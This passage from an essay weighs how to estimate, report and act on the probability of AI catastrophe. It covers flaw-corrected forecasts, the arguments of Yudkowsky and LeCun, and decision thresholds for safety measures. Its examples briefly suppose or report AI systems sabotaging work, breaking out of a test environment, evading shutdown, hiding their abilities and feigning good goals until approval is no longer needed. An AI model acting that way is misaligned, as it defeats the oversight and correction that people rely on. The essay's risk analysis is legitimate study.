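All four cases contain unjustified numbers or mistaken claims, but only some of the dangers turned out to be much greater than people had said. The difference comes from P(*X* | not *A*). One rocket in 25 had failed, so if the NASA managers' reasoning was flawed, the risk was at least a few percent. But even if the calculation about stars was flawed, there were theoretical reasons to doubt that strangelets existed. These cases are famous because something went wrong or people quarrelled in public, so we can't use them to estimate how often safety arguments fail in general.

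*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares advanced AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. It concedes that the engineers had better evidence for their probabilities, but considers this a difference of degree, since they too had no large trials of the shuttle and relied on expert judgement. That seems to understate the difference, because the safety officer could draw on the record of thousands of rockets and there is no such record for superintelligence. The comparison still shows that a confident claim of safety may deserve little weight even when its critics can't measure the danger precisely.

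### Confident forecasts in both directions

Suppose two people argue about AI. One has an argument for a 99% chance of doom, and the other has an argument for a 0.1% chance. A listener gives each argument an 80% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 10% without it. The first argument should leave her with

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10% = 81%,

and the second with

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.1%.

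The pessimist's estimate changes far more in percentage points, but the two changes are nearly equal in odds. The odds of doom fall by a factor of 23 in the first case and rise by a factor of 21 in the second.

Both sides also need about the same confidence in their arguments. If the listener would otherwise put the risk at 10%, even an argument that doom is certain must have a 98.9% chance of being sound to raise her estimate to 99%. An argument that doom is impossible must have a 99% chance of being sound to lower it to 0.1%. Few arguments about a machine that doesn't exist yet can deserve that much confidence.

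The correction applies to a probability taken directly from an argument. Somebody who still believes 99% after considering how she might be wrong shouldn't apply it again. Hinton's two estimates from 2024 show the difference, since only the lower one allowed for other people's opinions.

### The case for near-certain doom

Yudkowsky and Soares think their confidence is justified even after allowing for the chance that their argument is wrong. Their forecast depends on how people build the AI. MIRI, where both work, expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods, but thinks sufficiently aggressive policies could prevent it. Someone can therefore accept their forecast and still have a much lower overall p(doom).

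*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that developers don't choose an AI's goals the way an engineer chooses the parts of an engine. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, and nobody knows what goals this has produced. By the book's account, only a tiny share of possible goals would be best served by a world full of thriving people. The goals could also change as the system became more capable, or a careless competitor could build a worse system. People learn to make most machines safe by studying failures, which would be impossible if an AI's failure killed everyone.

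On this view there are many ways to fail and only one narrow way to succeed, so finding a mistake in one part of the case does little to lower the estimated risk. Suppose there are five independent dangers, each with a 60% chance of being fatal. The chance of surviving them all is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If one turns out to be imaginary, the chance rises only to 2.6%. The reasoning resembles CERN's use of several arguments for safety, except that here the independent arguments are for disaster.

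Extreme confidence can be justified. Ord and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with observing that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. A person can reasonably expect a particular ticket to lose even if she misunderstands how the machine draws the numbers, because the ticket would lose under nearly any way of drawing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that good outcomes from superintelligence are similarly rare.

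Critics reply that the dangers aren't independent, because they rest on shared premises. Christiano objected in 2022 that even if people get only one attempt with an AI that could defeat them, they can learn a great deal from weaker systems first. If those lessons carry over, several of the dangers shrink together. That argument is as hard to verify as the one it opposes, because an AI too weak to win has different incentives from one that could.

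In 2024, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized the practice of judging which goals an AI is likely to have by counting the possible ones. Training doesn't give every possible goal the same chance. Far more programs fit a network's training examples and fail on new ones than fit both, so a similar count would predict that neural networks never work outside training, but they often do. Supporters of the counting argument can answer that success on new examples shows what a system can do but not why it does it. An AI that wants to help people and one that wants to be left in charge might behave identically until the second no longer needed people's approval.

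This answer shows that bad goals are possible, and perhaps likely, but not that good ones are as rare as winning lottery tickets. MIRI itself says only that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue goals and "very likely" to pursue the wrong ones. If each of these means 95%, with the second conditional on the first, the chance of both is about 90%. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 99% if the shared premises are true and 10% if they are false. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that they are false, her overall estimate is about 81%, however many separate dangers follow from them. To stay near 99%, she must be almost sure of the premises or have reasons to expect catastrophe even if they are false.

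### The case for very low estimates

LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% also needs a very reliable argument. He relies mainly on three claims, rather than on the physical difficulty of killing everyone, which some other sceptics point to. He argues that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, won't lead to human-level intelligence. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that humans have this desire because they evolved as a social species. And he expects engineers to build objectives and limits into AI and correct mistakes as they appear, gradually making it safe as they did with jet engines.

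If any one of these claims were enough to prevent catastrophe, his figure could be reasonable. Suppose each claim has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong would then be 0.1%, and if the risk of catastrophe in that case were 10%, the total risk would be 0.01%.

But the three claims don't protect against the same catastrophe in this way. LeCun is working on other designs that he expects to succeed where language models fail, so his first claim is mostly about when and how human-level AI will arrive. The second doesn't rule out an AI that takes control as a means to another goal. The third depends on people noticing and surviving early failures, which is less likely if the second is wrong. If there is a 5% chance that all three claims are wrong, and a 10% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is 0.5%, fifty times his estimate.

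LeCun could reject the 10% and say that the risk would be tiny even if all three of his arguments failed. If there is a 5% chance of that happening, he can keep his estimate only by putting the risk in that case below 0.2%. He would need a fourth argument to justify this, and the chance that it was wrong would also matter. Yudkowsky's position has a similar requirement at the other extreme, since the risk would have to stay very high even if his main reasons failed.

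### When a developer rates the risk as low

AI companies also publish their own assessments of the danger from misalignment. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in a way that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk very low, but not negligible. The rating covered the model as people were using it in the summer of 2025 and depended on the model's abilities and the safeguards then in place.

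Such a rating is compatible with a high p(doom), since people like Hubinger fear future AI systems more than today's. Low risks can also add up. If fifty successive models each carried an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 5%.

Because of this correction, a rating for one model doesn't transfer to the next. Suppose the argument for a model's safety has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the model can't keep its computers running without human help, the risk of an existential catastrophe might be only 1 in 100,000 even if it is misaligned, so the chance of a flaw adds one in a million to the estimated risk. If a later model could run the world's industry, the risk given a flaw might be 20%, and the same 10% chance of a flaw would add two percentage points, even if the developer's tests and reasoning were equally good.

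Feynman's warning about the seals also applies to AI incidents. When an AI breaks into an outside system during a test and people contain it, the developer may conclude that its safeguards worked. But if nobody expected the break-in, the incident also shows that the developer didn't fully understand the AI, and the next break-in may go further.

### The risk given a flaw

The correction replaces one difficult estimate with two others, and P(*X* | not *A*) is usually the harder of them. A forecaster can learn something about how often similar arguments fail, but she has to judge the risk if this one fails without knowing what the flaw would be. In the table, the chance of a flaw stays at 20% and only her estimate of P(*X* | not *A*) changes.

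| Risk if the argument is flawed | An argument for 99% leads to | An argument for 0.1% leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 81% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 89% | 10.1% |

The optimistic forecast depends almost entirely on the guess, while the pessimistic one hardly depends on it. When someone corrects a 0.1% estimate to 2.1%, about two percentage points of the result are her own guess of 10% divided by five. If she chose 10% because small numbers made her uncomfortable, the result is no better than the guess titotal's friend Ed made about the supervolcano.

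If used carelessly, the method would make every activity look dangerous, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. A misaligned superintelligence is different because people can describe how it might come to exist and why it might take control, even though they disagree about every step.

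The forecaster can make her guess less arbitrary by asking what she would believe if she had never heard the argument. She might use her prior from past cases, or the estimates of people who reject the argument for reasons she respects. Either source can be wrong, and so can her reasoning about what to believe if the argument fails. A second line of evidence helps more than another correction, as long as it doesn't rest on the same mistake as the original argument.

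## Reporting the estimate and deciding with it

People make forecasts for many reasons, and Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among them. A forecaster who wants to help somebody make a decision has to report more than a number. The table shows what she might report alongside a hypothetical estimate of 5%.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A misaligned AI drives humanity extinct or permanently disempowers it |
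| Deadline | The end of 2050 |
| Conditions | Governments and companies work on safety about as hard as they do now |
| Method | Conditional steps, compared with past cases and corrected for a 20% chance that the argument is flawed |
| Range | 1% to 20% |
| Assumption that moves it most | Machines can run the world's essential industry by 2050 (50% likely): 9% if they can, 1% if they can't |
| What would change it | An AI evades shutdown for a week by the end of 2028: 13.6% if it happens, 2.6% if not |

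The last two rows are especially useful to readers who disagree with her. Someone who is sure that machines will run industry by 2050 can see that her estimate would then be 9%.

The estimator should also state what the estimate is for. In *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) point out that an insurer needs an accurate probability, while an official ranking dangers only needs to know which is more likely. People who want to work together may only need to agree on an upper limit.

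Rowe and Beard also recommend attaching a level of confidence to a probability, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The level reflects how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. But the panel's wording could mislead readers about extinction, because it uses "very unlikely" for anything from 0% to 10%, which would include an 8% chance that everyone dies. The number should therefore appear beside the words.

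In *Analytic Confidence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) distinguish three parts of confidence in an estimate: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the estimate. Suppose two dangers each have a probability of 5%, and a precaution against either is worthwhile only above 10%. Nobody will learn more about the first danger this year, but a test will soon move the estimate for the second to either 20% or 1%. Neither precaution is worthwhile today, but officials should prepare the second one in case the test raises the estimate to 20%.

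### When a range is more informative

Rowe and Beard cite a study that put the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war between America and Russia at 0.001% to 7%, with 90% confidence. They warn that officials often replace such a range with its middle or one of its ends, or conclude that the danger is too uncertain to matter. They think the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 7%, the overall probability is at least 0.7%, which is 700 times the lower end.

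In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they don't. Economists now call the second Knightian uncertainty, and people waiting for the first superintelligence face it. *We're all going to die?* argues that treating p(doom) like lottery odds creates "an illusion of precision", but accepts such numbers if everyone understands that they express subjective confidence.

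Some philosophers go further and argue that a person's belief need not be a single number even in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a theory in which a set of probability functions represents her belief. The set is like a committee in her head, each member of which has precise credences. The lowest and highest credences in an event are its lower and upper probabilities. Each member updates on new evidence. If the members range from 1% to 50%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of three moves the range to 2.9%–75%, so learning something can widen the range.

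Reporting only the two ends of a range leaves out part of what a forecaster believes. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe between 10% and 50% without a safety measure, and between 9% and 45% with it. The ranges overlap so much that the measure seems to have no clear effect. But if she thinks the measure would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is, then she thinks it helps.

The economist Charles Manski argues that policy analysts should report intervals when their data can't support a single prediction, and that officials can still choose sensibly with them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, doubts that any satisfactory rule tells a person how to act on credences that span a range. He considers two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10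 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. But if her credence in the event ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of the first bet ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of the second from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. A rule that lets her refuse any bet with an expected loss at some credence in her range would let her refuse both and miss a certain gain of $5.

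In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga assumes too much about rationality and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. For instance, someone who knows both bets are coming can plan to take both.

Deciding whether to pay for a safety measure forces a government to make a trade-off, but one decision shows only whether officials acted as if the probability of catastrophe was above or below some threshold. If the whole estimated range is on one side of that threshold, they don't need a more precise number.

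### The case against using these figures in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024, and reissued it more than two years later because p(doom) had become so prominent in public debate. In the new preface, they say they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They object only to using existential risk estimates in public policy.

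Narayanan and Kapoor's first complaint is that nobody has validated a method for producing these estimates. Grey and Segerie likewise find no standard way to calculate p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the lack of a reference class or a theory, and to how little a track record shows about skill at forecasting rare events. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never reported less than 1%, a judge using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to tell with 95% confidence which was better. With another common score, the judge would need about a hundred million.

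Second, people trust these estimates more than they should, because most other published risk figures come from some tested method. Officials may also misread them. Lina Khan, when she chaired America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. They think experts are expressing vague fears as precise numbers, which officials then interpret as vague fears again.

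The third objection is political. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbade companies to release AI models that anyone can download and modify, it would owe an explanation to everyone the ban made worse off, and an expert's estimate of 10% would not be enough. They want governments to reject limits on AI development, because they believe such limits would probably increase existential risk, and to choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible.

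### Which mistake is worse

If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is negligible, or that limits on AI would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation therefore depends on some of the knowledge they say nobody has. They could answer that governments should leave people free when in doubt, but leaving AI companies free may expose everyone else to a danger they never agreed to.

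In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price puts the burden of proof on people who would dismiss a risk. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real attack is worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

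Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard for the acceptable risk from an AI that could destroy humanity. There are 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a crude upper limit, and hardly any published estimate of the risk from AI is that low.

Both sides demand more proof from whoever risks the worse mistake. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the two possible mistakes for a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to sign results in extinction, while governments that wrongly sign lose economic, medical and military benefits and may fall behind countries that stay out. Extinction is clearly worse, so Price has a good case that officials must take the danger seriously. But this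 alone doesn't justify the treaty, because governments have to weigh a small chance of extinction against a nearly certain loss.

That comparison requires credences, and an official who calls the risk negligible is relying on one too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can, in principle, give probabilities to unique events. They therefore disagree with forecasters about whether these particular estimates are good enough, which depends on how precise an estimate the decision requires.

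### An outcome that depends on choices

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the danger seriously but calls "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept, because people's choices could make doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He became frustrated when employees of AI companies quoted their probabilities fatalistically, as if their own work had no influence on the result.

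Publishing a forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose the risk is 20% if governments do nothing and 4% if they act, and they will act if the published estimate is at least 10% but not otherwise. Any published estimate of 10% or more then lowers the risk to 4%, and any lower estimate leaves it at 20%. No single published number can be correct, but a forecaster can correctly publish both conditional probabilities.

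This largely answers Nielsen's objection, as long as forecasters report the conditions. Rowe and Beard take most published estimates to assume roughly the present level of effort, but a forecaster may instead have guessed what governments will do. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* commented that some optimists probably expect regulation or a ban. Citing their low estimates as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake.

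### The threshold for a safety measure

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a certain measure, *e* the fraction of that risk the measure would remove, and *c* its cost as a fraction of the loss at stake. On average, the measure saves *p* × *e* of the loss, so it is worthwhile if

*p* > *c*/*e*.

If a measure costs a thousandth of the loss and removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth taking if the risk is above 0.001/0.1, or 1%. People who put the risk at 2%, 10% and 50% expect the measure to save two, ten and fifty times its cost, so they should all support it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% expects it to save less than a third of its cost and should oppose it.

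| Cost, as a share of the loss | Threshold if it removes 1% of the risk | If it removes 10% | If it removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 1/10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1/1,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1/100 | never worthwhile | 10% | 2% |

If a government values each life at $1 million, a 0.1% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of $8 trillion. For someone who puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss is $80 trillion, and a research programme that costs $8 billion would be worthwhile if it removed at least one ten-thousandth of the risk.

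Another of Hanania's readers thought that estimates of 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, which is true of any measure unless its threshold is between them. Suppose that halting the development of superintelligence would do 5% as much harm as the catastrophe and would remove 80% of the risk. The threshold is then 6.25% (5% divided by 80%), so someone whose estimate is 17% should support a halt and someone whose estimate is 2% should not.

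People may also disagree about *e*, the share of the risk that a measure removes. Someone may put the probability of catastrophe at 50% because she thinks safety measures hardly work. If she expects a measure that costs a thousandth of the loss to remove only a thousandth of the risk, she has no reason to support it. And if limits on AI would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, *e* is negative and no estimate of the probability is high enough to justify them.

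Estimating *e* requires knowing how the catastrophe would come about. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two sceptics of environmental predictions of doom, recommends examining the routes to disaster for a similar reason. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast would not have warned the company about laptops. Similarly, a government that knew that p(doom) was 10% still wouldn't know whether to guard laboratories, inspect data centres or pay for alignment research.

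The threshold also depends on whose losses count. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk from AI aren't making the decisions, and compared AI executives to bankers before the 2008 crisis. If an executive's company pays the whole cost of a measure, but he cares about only a tenth of the loss it might prevent, his threshold rises from 1% to 10%. He could then refuse a measure the public should want, even if everyone agreed that the risk was 5%.

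### Choosing without agreeing on a probability

When the threshold falls inside the range of credible estimates, officials can look for a policy that does acceptably across the whole range. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes two rules that climate economists use. Under the max-min rule, officials choose the policy with the best worst case. Under the min-max regret rule, they work out how far each policy could fall short of the one that would have been best in hindsight, and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

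The next table applies both rules to the measure with the 1% threshold and to the halt, for estimates between 0.3% and 10%. Losses are averages, in thousandths of the total at stake, and include the policy's cost.

| Policy | Loss at 0.3% | Loss at 10% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| Safety measure | 3.7 | 91 | 21 |
| Halt | 50.6 | 70 | 47.6 |

The max-min rule picks the halt because its worst loss, 70, is the lowest. The regret rule picks the safety measure because its loss is never far from that of the best choice. Max-min depends only on the worst case, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* warns that it is often too conservative.

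Both rules leave room for disagreement about probabilities, because someone still has to decide which estimates belong in the range. If officials also treat 50% as credible, doing nothing could lose 500 and the safety measure 451, while the halt would lose at most 150. They would then choose the halt under either rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In effect, this would rule out any policy that isn't worthwhile on the lowest estimate, including the safety measure above, which everyone who puts the risk above 1% should want. A robust policy should also do tolerably well if the risk is high. Sarma and colleagues favour evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research, which are useful in many scenarios, but acknowledge that these may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives within a few years.

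Officials can also prepare an expensive policy now and decide later whether to use it. The forecaster's 5% estimate is below the 6.25% threshold for a halt, but if an AI evaded shutdown for a week, her estimate would rise to 13.6% and she should then support a halt. Governments could agree in advance on how to halt development and what evidence would trigger it. Such a plan works only if the evidence arrives while a halt is still possible, which is doubtful if an AI can hide its abilities.

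### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Counting future generations greatly lowers the threshold. Suppose ten quadrillion people could live if humanity survives. A project that cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, and so seem better than a hospital certain to save 9,000. If the loss is infinite, any reduction in the risk outweighs every ordinary good. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

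They extend the warning to ordinary catastrophes, since even a 1% risk to billions of lives could justify drastic policies. But 1% isn't a tiny probability, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. If 1% is a sound estimate, the expected loss is 80 million lives among people alive today, and a drastic policy may well be justified. Their objection has to be that the 1% estimate is unreliable.

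The comparison with Pascal is more convincing against someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion but still wants it to override everything else. When the probability is that small, nobody can tell whether a project helps or harms. A law that delays AI might prevent a takeover, or it might delay a medicine that would have stopped a deadly plague, and a small error in estimating either effect could reverse the sign of *e*.

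A rule of ignoring every probability below, say, one in a million would let a thousand companies each ignore a risk of one in two million, although together they would create a risk of about 0.05%. The cut-off would have to apply to their combined risk, and somebody would have to decide which risks to combine. Another option is to limit the weight given to future people. This stops the loss from growing without end, but it requires an ethical judgement that can't be derived from a forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can support many safety measures without settling these questions, because the measures are worthwhile even if she counts only people now alive.
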